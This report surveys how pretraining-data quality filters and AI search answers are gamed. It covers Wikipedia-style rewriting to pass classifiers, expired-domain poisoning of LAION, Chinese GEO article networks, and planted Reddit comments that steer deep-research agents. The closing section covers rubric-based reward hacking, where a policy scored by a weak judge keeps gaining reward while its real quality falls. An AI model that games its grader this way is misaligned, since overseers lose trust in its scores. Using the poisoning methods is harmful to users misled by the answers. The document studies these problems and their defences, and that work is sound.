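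## Quality filters for training data, 2019 to 2026

One of the most widely used sources of training text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives copies away. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that more than 80 per cent of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Since 2019, developers have tried several proxies for quality when choosing which crawled pages to keep.

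### From Reddit votes to a classifier

To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three upvotes. A link counted as a recommendation, as it did in early Google, but other users also had to endorse it. OpenAI never released the collection, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open replica. One per cent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the biggest contributors were British and American news sites such as the BBC. A spammer with a few spare accounts could probably have met the three-upvote threshold, but had no reason to do so to get pages into training data before the filter was known.

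For GPT-3, OpenAI switched to a classifier whose examples of good text, or reference texts, were Wikipedia, books and web pages chosen through Reddit. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that the filter discarded about 98.7 per cent of the crawl.

Gao tested whether stricter filtering of this kind was always better, using six settings that discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of documents. Each setting processed enough of the crawl to yield 40 gigabytes, so a stricter filter didn't mean less training text. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy across 13 tasks rose and then fell, although several tasks showed no clear trend.

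Gao suspected that this was Goodhart's law at work, with a stricter filter increasingly selecting pages that merely look like the reference texts. In a further test, the shares of documents resembling books and PubMed abstracts, which are summaries of biomedical papers, both fell as filtering got stricter. The filter was apparently discarding medical research because it didn't look like the pages people share on Reddit.

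### Whose writing scored well

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those twice as long scored 9 percentage points higher, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

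Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest. Scores were about one point higher where home values were twice as high, and the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. But a strict filter can magnify a small difference. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the first group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A cut-off that admits 1 per cent of the second group's pages will admit about 1.7 per cent of the first group's.

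The researchers also compared the quality scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable with those of 7,700 articles from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). That alone doesn't prove the scores were the same, but with samples this large, the shares of the two groups that passed differed by only about 2 percentage points at any cut-off. The fact-checkers rated whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate articles. Even so, a filter that tracked factual reliability should have separated the groups better.

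The filter did little better with 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. The filter scored essays on whether advertisements exaggerate much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, perhaps because travel questions invite personal stories.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

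Resemblance to Wikipedia is a crude measure of quality. By 2024 developers could have a language model read and grade each page instead, but grading every page is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu, a single dataset that had already been filtered, would cost about $46 million with a relatively cheap Google model. Developers therefore have a large model grade a sample of pages and train a small classifier to imitate its grades.

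*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how developers built FineWeb-Edu. They started from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens they had extracted from Common Crawl and cleaned with simple rules.

1. They had Llama 3 70B, a large open model, score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. They trained a small model on 410,000 of those scores. It predicts the score from a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a page's content.
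3. They compared its decisions with Llama's on the other 50,000 pages. At a threshold of 3, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82 per cent.
4. They ran it on all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages with 3 or more.

A threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The developers chose 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge and reasoning tests with results on other tests.

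Llama added up points according to this scale, shortened here from the prompt:

| Points | What the page offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Relevant material, but superficial or badly organised |
| 3 | A coherent introduction to ideas taught at school |
| 4 | Clear and substantial teaching material, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Outstanding, thorough and easy to follow |

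None of the criteria covers accuracy, so a clear lesson containing a false claim could earn four points unless Llama detected the error and lowered the score. The developers also prompted Llama to focus on school-level knowledge, to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. As a result, a specialist page on heart failure can lose points for being too difficult.

The small classifier adds errors of its own. If it wrongly accepted as many pages as it wrongly rejected, an F1 score of 82 per cent would mean that 18 of every 100 pages it accepted had a Llama score below 3. Llama's scores for some of the other 82 may also have been wrong.

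The filter for DCLM, another public dataset from 2024, again used reference texts, but different ones. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, these were a collection of instructions paired with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A web page scores well on this filter if it reads like a helpful reply to a question.

Newer filters score pages on more qualities. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu method to German and added scores for coherence and information. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored factual accuracy separately and kept only pages above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. Accuracy is the right quality to target, but the scorer is a fairly small language model that reads a page in pieces of 512 tokens, so it can recognise some errors but can't look up a claim.

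### Why imperfect filters still help

The strongest argument for these filters is that models trained on filtered text score higher on tests. FineWeb-Edu's developers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its filtered version, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

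The method also works in other languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) filtered text with a multilingual classifier and raised average accuracy from 40.2 to 42.4 per cent in Chinese and from 36.4 to 38.6 per cent in Spanish. French text selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages produced a slightly better model than text selected by a French classifier. Turki and colleagues couldn't tell whether such classifiers detect something about meaning or just formatting that good examples share across languages.

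Some of the gain may be specific to the tests, because a filter that selects school-like text should help most with school-like questions. The filter may also select the test questions themselves. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark documents into a larger collection, ranked everything with four quality classifiers, and concluded that DCLM's classifier in particular would increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data.

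When Nait Saada and colleagues made their filters stricter, the resulting models usually improved on science questions but eventually got worse at predicting the reference texts. This casts doubt on developers' common assumption that a filter finds text similar to the reference set, and suggests that the gains have another explanation.

A page can score higher than one that is more typical of the reference set because the score depends on a ratio. Suppose page A is six times as likely as an average page to occur in the reference set and six times as likely to occur in the crawl. Page B is twice as likely to occur in the reference set but half as likely to occur in the crawl. A's score is 6/(6 + 6), or 0.5, and B's is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. B scores higher because it is less like the rest of the crawl. That difference is useful because much of the crawl is junk.

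The researchers then tested whether a filter could improve on its own reference set. They used a first filter to select the top 20 per cent of a crawl, which gave them a reference set of "good" text large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set answered 50.1 per cent of test questions correctly. A second filter used the same set as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of pages it selected answered 53.8 per cent correctly. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text.

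In another experiment, they checked whether higher-scoring text was better in general. If it were, training on it should also help a model predict lower-scoring text. Training on the good text did help when they made the bad text by shuffling words, but not when they used the classifier's scores to separate good from bad. The scores seem to reflect style and subject more than general quality.

Even removing junk may matter less with more computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but the unfiltered sample gave the best predictions once models had at least 330 million parameters and went over the data enough times. The researchers estimate that not filtering could become the best choice for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens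 at around 10³⁰ calculations. That is far more than any known training run has used, so filters remain useful for now.

### The Wikipedia-style experiment

A filter that removes junk well can still be easy to fool. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether changing only a page's style could get it past a filter. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two others released by Nvidia.

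| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Documents newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% or about 7% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu, but the main text gives 6 per cent and reports over 7 per cent for the Mixtral classifier. The paper's table lists only mean scores, so it doesn't show which figure for FineWeb-Edu is correct.

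Either figure is large compared with the share the filter normally accepts. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens. If it keeps a similar share of documents, accepting another 6 per cent would make the accepted set about two thirds larger, before subtracting any documents that were accepted originally but rejected after rewriting.

One of the original texts was a customer's cheerful review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips, which scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which had a heading and called the customer "the user", scored 2.76. That rounds to 3 and would pass if the developers' rounding rule applied. A lesson on binary code that had already scored 4.17 barely changed. The researchers also rewrote texts in 26 subject areas, from science to literature, and average scores rose in all of them.

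Some increases are justified, because the scale explicitly gives points for coherence and clear writing, and tidying a messy page improves both. The rewriting model may also have dropped or altered some facts despite its instructions. But it is hard to argue that the tea review became more useful for teaching children.

To find the source of the errors, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 documents on the same scale. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which was used in place of the original annotator. The researchers infer that much of the small classifier's weakness comes from the model it was trained to imitate.

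This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The researchers picked the documents whose scores had changed most, then balanced the sample so that every Llama score was equally common. High scores are rare on the web, so this sample had far more of them than usual, and some were probably chance overestimates that any second judge would lower. The 0.77 gap may therefore exaggerate how much Llama overrates ordinary pages.

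Developers also rewrite web text in this style to make better training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite two such projects, from 2024 and 2025, and point out that both rewrote text only after filtering it. The order matters because the filter then scores the original page. If a publisher rewrites the page first, the filter scores only the improved presentation. In both cases, a model may learn more easily from the clean prose, but rewriting does not correct false claims in the original.

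### Expired domains and the choice of what to crawl

Spammers buy expired domains for their links, but a buyer can also use one to insert content into a training dataset. Some datasets, especially those of captioned images, are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files separately. If a domain on the list expires, its new owner can change what later users download.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. A dataset's publisher can prevent this by including a digital fingerprint of each file, so that a changed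 file fails the check. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resizing.

Text datasets are less exposed to domain purchases because Common Crawl stores copies of the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can influence only later crawls. Wikipedia's saved copies are vulnerable in a different way, because Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker could insert a falsehood just before an article is copied and have it preserved.

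Common Crawl also uses links to decide what to collect. Its first crawler, in 2008, used PageRank. Baack reports that since 2017 Common Crawl has relied on *harmonic centrality*, which measures how close a domain is to all the others through links. Domains with higher scores are more likely to enter the crawl and have more of their pages collected. Common Crawl confirms that its crawler uses both harmonic centrality and PageRank to set priorities.

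In the standard definition, every domain that can reach the target adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest route:

score = sum of (1 ÷ number of links to the target)

A domain that links directly to a site adds 1 to the site's score, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain three links away adds a third. Suppose the web has 100 million domains and nearly all are three links away from a popular site. That site scores about 33 million. If it links to an unknown site, nearly all domains are four links away from the unknown site, which scores about 25 million. A farm of 1,000 domains that no outside domain links to would give its target a score of only 1,000.

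This supports a Common Crawl engineer's view, reported by Baack, that the measure resists spam better than alternatives. It resists isolated link farms very well, but it makes a single link from a well-connected site extremely valuable, and buyers wanted such links when crude link schemes became risky. Common Crawl's staff also watch for clusters of spam sites that could trap the crawler, and step in by hand.

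### Whether anyone has exploited these weaknesses

Researchers have shown that the weaknesses exist, but there is little evidence that anyone has used them to get bad text into a model. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since two datasets came out. They found one in the smaller dataset, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They also examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. Their search covered only images and ended in 2022.

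Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false pages that look like good ones could harm a model, but they didn't find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl. They mainly measured how well models predict text, so they could have missed a modest amount of convincing misinformation. In a controlled test, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that many web pages with planted comments passed a standard quality classifier.

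Search marketers have started to take an interest in harmonic centrality. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, describes a free tool for comparing a domain's centrality with its competitors'. Marketers theorize that a more central site appears in more crawls, so a model sees more of it and mentions it more often. The first step is well supported, and a page collected in several crawls could also appear several times in FineWeb, because its developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. The claim that models then mention the site more often is a guess. Burns, who works for Common Crawl and also in marketing, thinks genuine authority is probably the main reason models cite prominent sites.

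FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so a publisher could test drafts against it, but passing the filter brings the publisher no reward by itself. The publisher can check whether Common Crawl collected a page, but usually can't tell whether a company trained on it, and the page's effect on a finished model may be too small to notice.

Bad pages could also pass the filter without anyone trying to game it. A publisher who uses a language model to mass-produce articles for search will often get tidy, impersonal prose with headings, much like the rewritten tea review. If that style raises quality scores, the filter will admit more of those articles whether or not they are true.

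## Publishers writing for AI answers, 2023 to 2026

A publisher gains more from getting a page into an AI assistant's answer than from getting it into training data. The answer may recommend the publisher's product, and it usually lists its sources, so the publisher can see whether the page was used. Marketers call writing or placing content for this purpose *generative engine optimisation*, or GEO.

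### How a page gets into an answer

An assistant with web search first decides whether to search at all. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, cites a study in which ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8 per cent of runs. When an assistant does search, a language model usually rewrites the question as several simpler queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each one. The assistant then passes text from the top pages to a model, which writes an answer and attaches citations to its sentences. Martinez expresses the chance of a citation as a product:

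chance of being cited = chance of a search × chance of being retrieved × chance that a retrieved page is cited

Suppose these are 50, 10 and 40 per cent, so an answer cites the page 2 per cent of the time. Rewriting the page to raise the last figure to 56 per cent would increase the citation rate to only 2.8 per cent. Doubling the chance of retrieval would increase it to 4 per cent.

In ordinary search, a publisher benefited from a page only when someone opened it. An AI assistant reads the page for the user, so it can recommend a company to users who never visit the company's page. Publishers that rely on advertising still need visits, and may lose them when the assistant answers the user directly.

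A page doesn't have to rank well in ordinary search to be cited in an AI answer. Martinez reports an audit of 4,706 queries in which 53 per cent of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, were missing from the ordinary top ten. More than a quarter were missing from the top 100.

### The experiment that gave GEO its name

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) built a simple assistant that gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. For each question, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model edit it in nine ways. They measured the page's share of the answer by counting the words in sentences that cited the page, giving more weight to sentences near the start.

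| Edit to the page | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| Adding citations | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| A more authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Repeating keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

Quotations, statistics and citations are signs of a well-researched page, and here a language model added them without doing any research. In one published example, the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots at work, with no source for the 70% figure, and the article gained 65.5 per cent in visibility. Martinez points out that the experiment did little to make sure the added evidence was true. He would separate honest GEO from manipulation by asking whether the edit leaves the facts unchanged,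 whether a reader can verify the evidence, whether the page hides instructions to a model, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose.

The paper's "up to 40%" is a relative gain for a page the assistant has already been given, though marketers often present it as a promise about ranking in ChatGPT. The gain also reduces other pages' shares. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, adding citations raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115 per cent and cut the top page's by 30 per cent. They repeated part of the test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where adding quotations raised a page's share by about a fifth. But they uploaded the pages as files, so this test skipped retrieval too. Most later research has also kept the set of retrieved pages fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

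Later tests found less benefit from the recipes. Martinez reports that in C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain. None of the three was in question answering, and gains shrank as more pages used the same method. Another test, SAGEO Arena, added retrieval from 171,003 documents, and its results suggest that edits that help a page once a model is reading it can make the page harder to find. Rewriting a page's body text made the page about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20 and about 6 per cent less likely to be cited in the end.

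In the studies Martinez reviewed, a page's relevance to the question and its position among the retrieved pages most consistently affected whether an assistant used it. In one study, models given conflicting sources favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone. Signs of expertise may therefore influence an assistant's choice of sources less than they influence people comparing its answers.

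The evidence about traffic is as weak as it was for author boxes. On one website, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some pages, but visits to the untouched pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT.

### A network of paid articles

GEO vendors in China write promotional articles for paying clients and publish them on platforms that AI assistants read. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a company they had made up and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three platforms for the other clients those accounts promoted and found more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it posted for several clients, shared titles with another account, or repeatedly posted about the same client at the same time as other accounts.

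They found 3,755 accounts this way and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 apparent paid placements. Most of the clients sold ordinary things such as bicycles, dehumidifiers and cat food, but 17 per cent of the placements for lesser-known clients were for health products and 14 per cent were for financial services.

The placement count is an estimate. Only the two articles the researchers ordered are certain to have been paid for, and only 11 per cent of the placements name an identified client in the title. Software inferred the rest from the wording of titles and the accounts' histories. In a check of 72 accounts, an annotator judged seven to be independent, but the classification rule had put five of those seven in the network. Missed accounts could also make the count too low, because the search probably missed about a third of the accounts it could have reached on Bilibili,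 the main platform in the study.

The accounts take names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they mix placements with reposted news so that the whole feed looks like industry coverage. They have few followers. The median network account on Bilibili had nine, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets in the same searches. The accounts can succeed without the readers that earlier fake experts on web pages needed, as long as a search engine retrieves them. One account with a news-style name and three followers had placed 915 articles for 44 clients, and Metaso, a Chinese AI search engine, cited it in reply to a question about private hospitals.

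Articles on the main group of Bilibili accounts also changed format. Ranked lists and answers to questions such as "Which liver tablets are best?" rose from 16 per cent of placements in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts.

### How much of this reaches the answers

Tang and colleagues put nine product and service questions to nine assistants, including Baidu's Wenxin, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini, and tried to trace every cited page they could still retrieve. There were 1,580 of these. Since nobody labels a paid article, they counted in three ways:

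| Level | Which cited pages count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages written by a known network account | 4.5% |
| Extended | The strict pages, plus copies with a matching title and pages whose byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | The extended pages, plus any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict count misses copies on other sites. The broad one includes honest coverage, so a real magazine's review of a client's bicycle counts towards the 20 per cent. The researchers chose the questions because the network's clients were targeting them, so none of the three shares is an estimate for AI answers in general.

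Wenxin cited the network most, at 18 per cent on the strict count. It drew 27 per cent of its citations from Baijiahao, a Baidu-owned platform where anybody can publish. DeepSeek cited the network least, at 5 per cent on the broad count.

In a second set of 14 questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52 per cent of 334 answers and the category's leading brand in 68 per cent. These figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions, because some clients are popular in their own right and an assistant might have named them anyway. Measuring the articles' effect would require comparing clients with similar brands that bought no articles, or the same brand with and without them, rather than comparing clients with category leaders.

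Other results make a simple effect less likely. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to be named. The assistants named the client in at least 79 per cent of answers in five categories and in at most 17 per cent in four others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59 per cent of the time when a cited page named it and 15 per cent of the time when none did, but a well-known brand will appear in both places anyway. Some of the models were also old by late 2026, including the versions of GPT-4o that the researchers used for ChatGPT.

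The strongest evidence that this kind of publishing affects AI answers comes from a bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about it, many describing "one king and four queens" of road bikes, with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this supposedly traditional hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The assistants did even better with a stock-advisory firm, mentioning its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers about whether it was reliable, despite articles defending it.

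### China's crackdown and the network's response

There is more direct evidence that planted pages work. On 15 March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a paid service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Real popularity can't explain the recommendation, because the product didn't exist. However, one demonstration is little evidence of how often the trick works.

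Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable. According to Tang and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April, and in its bulletin of 2 September it described malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

The number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall after the broadcast, but the placements' titles changed. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the share of placements with ranking titles fell from 50 per cent in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14 to 22 per cent.

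The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In early September, 71 of its 80 new articles were not rankings. Many warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" standing. The switch coincided with the bulletin, but we can't tell from the titles alone whether the vendor was avoiding the regulator or the client had asked for something new.

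### Deep-research agents and pages anyone can edit

A *deep-research agent* is an assistant that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. One bad page is only a small part of what it reads, so it ought to be harder to mislead. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech with 176 questions in 11 groups, on topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

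User-written pages, mostly on Reddit, made up 17 to 23 per cent of what three open agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming up across their many searches. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different product-comparison questions. Among commercial agents, user-written pages accounted for 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748.

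The researchers then simulated an attack on the three open agents by altering search results inside their own system, without publishing anything on the web. When an agent retrieved a single page with a short added recommendation for a made-up business or product, its report mentioned that business or product 38 to 51 per cent of the time. The agents often didn't retrieve the page, so only 22 to 37 per cent of all reports mentioned it. The paper's abstract doesn't make this distinction and gives the higher range as a share of generated reports.

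When agents retrieved a made-up alternative to a roadside-assistance club, 45 to 100 per cent of their reports included it, depending on the agent. The range for a made-up cryptocurrency was 0 to 30 per cent. The researchers guess that models are more sceptical of an unknown currency. In a separate test with 460 questions about poorly studied supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

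All three agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the commercial agents without planting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They also didn't measure how long a planted comment would stay up before a forum's moderators removed it. After they released a draft, though, moderators of a supplements forum reported that people were already trying to plant such comments, and changed their rules.

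### Companies that rank themselves first

Software companies in the United States publish lists of the "best" products in their field on their own blogs and rank themselves first, which is cheaper than running a network of accounts. Some also trade mentions with competitors, much as site owners once exchanged links.

In early 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray examined seven companies that had recently lost 29 to 49 per cent of their visibility in Google's ordinary results, and found self-promotional lists on all seven sites (*Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, 2026). One site had 340 of them, but another had only 10 among 1,700 articles. Ray warned that the losses could have other causes, since many of the sites had also expanded quickly and a detector classified the articles she tested as AI-generated. A few other sites had lost visibility without relying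 on these lists. Because she chose sites that had already lost visibility, her analysis can't show how many companies published the same kind of lists and lost none.

In October she reported results for 100 queries about business software. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that when Google's AI answers cited a page on which a brand had ranked itself first, they left that brand out of the recommendation 83 per cent of the time. Google could therefore use a company's own list to recommend its rivals. But the figure needs a baseline to show whether such pages help the brand. If a little-known brand would otherwise appear in 5 per cent of answers, it would still benefit from appearing in 17 per cent.

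Ray took the result, along with recent changes to Google's documentation, as a sign that Google would soon release a major update. She has a commercial interest in this, because she runs a consultancy and has spent much of the year working with companies that Google has demoted. Rijo reports that other practitioners dispute one piece of her evidence for the forecast. She thought Google had just started directing publishers to its raters' instructions on mass-produced and low-effort pages, but Search Engine Journal and Relevant Audience, a Bangkok agency, compared older copies of Google's guidance and found that it already pointed to those instructions in December 2025. This dispute doesn't affect the result from the 100 queries.

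### Google's response in 2026

On 15 May 2026, Google began counting "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing rules rather than a new rule. That month, Google (2026) also published a guide for site owners, intended to correct misconceptions about generative engine optimization (GEO). The guide says that ordinary SEO practices still matter and that producing many pages mainly to influence AI answers violates Google's policy on scaled content.

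Google's spam updates, which improve its detection of spam, became frequent, with four in 2026 by early October. Southern (2026) covers the June update, the second of the year, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

On 1 October Google told publishers that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it. The new text extends this review to titles, descriptions and image labels. According to Rijo, Google also rewrote its advice on fake authors around this time, and its public help pages now explain what it treats as low quality. Raters had been looking for invented authors since January 2025. The public advice is unlikely to stop publishers who are willing to invent authors, but it may lead honest publishers who use AI to check their articles more carefully.

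Planted comments are harder to deal with. Google's rules on user-generated spam cover forum posts, blog comments, uploaded files and accounts on hosting services, and Google acknowledges that site owners often don't know the spam is there. But a useful discussion is still mostly useful if one of its 201 comments is planted, and demoting the discussion would punish everyone who wrote the honest ones. Removing the planted comment is usually up to the forum's moderators. Google's rules also apply only to its own search results, although they may affect other assistants that draw on those results.

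### What the predictions got right

The network's change of titles is the best support from AI search for the prediction that a fix moves gaming to the next easiest feature to exploit. The accounts dropped the format that had attracted attention but kept promoting the same kinds of client. However, this evidence rests on timing, and no regulator or platform has run the experiment that would establish the cause.

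Features that are easy to add to a page have not reliably made it more visible in AI answers. Repeating keywords failed in the first generative engine optimization (GEO) experiment, and adding quotations and statistics, which worked there, has not worked reliably since. But the later tests used different assistants and questions, so they don't show that these features lost their value over time, as keywords did in the 1990s.

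There is also some evidence that outside checks matter. A vendor can't easily erase a regulator's penalty, and the assistants usually found it. A platform's reputation is a much weaker check when anyone can open an account there. Assistants cited 21 per cent of the Baijiahao accounts that had published articles for the clients in the first set of questions, and 1 per cent of such accounts on Bilibili.

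The made-up cryptocurrency is weak evidence against the prediction that gaming works best where quality is hardest to judge. Few people can evaluate a new currency, yet the agents resisted it better than they resisted a roadside-assistance firm. Each result comes from only a few questions, and neither involves the raters or reward models the prediction was mainly about.

Publishers could read the assistants' answers and see which pages they cited, so they could imitate those pages without a published standard. This fits the finding that publishers who don't know a ranking function copy whatever ranked highest before. It provides no evidence on whether Google's new guidance helped the imitators.

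Crude defences seem to put honest writers at risk. When Zhang and colleagues tried software that flags unnatural text, the planted recommendations read more smoothly than genuine posts, so a filter for awkward writing would have removed the genuine posts first.

Publishers get quick but noisy feedback from AI answers. In the audit of 4,706 queries, only 18 per cent of the pages cited in AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary Google results. Even so, about two years after the first GEO paper, question-and-ranking articles had become the main product of a network with hundreds of thousands of placements. Publishers' adaptation took much longer than a training run, but it was much faster than any observed gaming of a data filter.

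## Which defences worked, and their counterparts in training

Google made many tricks harder to pull off or less useful, though it never ended gaming. Most of its methods have a rough counterpart in reward training, data filtering or AI search, and researchers have measured several of these counterparts more carefully than anyone measured Google's methods.

### Secrecy and changing signals

Google kept Penguin's signals secret, but a developer can't hide a reward model from the policy, because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. The developer can, however, keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the results.

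*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that answered medical and science questions. Each question had a *rubric*, or list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked as met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

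A hidden judge detects this kind of gaming but doesn't prevent it. To make gaming harder, Yang and colleagues changed the signals by removing a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. All answers to the same question still faced the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. These are the largest model's average scores from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
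|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The method requires almost no extra resources, but it only slowed the decline. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the model trained on the full rubric had reached 67.5 per cent by then. On medical questions, removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

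Randomly removing criteria from the rubric fails when the criteria overlap. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5 per cent of the time, and the same trick still earns reward. Removing similar criteria together worked better. The larger models did not learn to cite sources with either the full rubric or random removal, and at step 600 they met fewer than 1 per cent of the citation criteria.

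### Learning from what was caught

Google's engineers could use the spam they caught as examples when revising a signal. The counterpart in training is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed why the old comparisons aren't enough. They trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test answers. But they agreed less and less about a policy's answers as it trained, because the original data didn't determine how to score these new kinds of answers.

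*MetaRubric* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, using the policy's errors to revise and reweight the criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric before training starts. Like fresh comparisons, both methods depend on a person or a model to detect errors.

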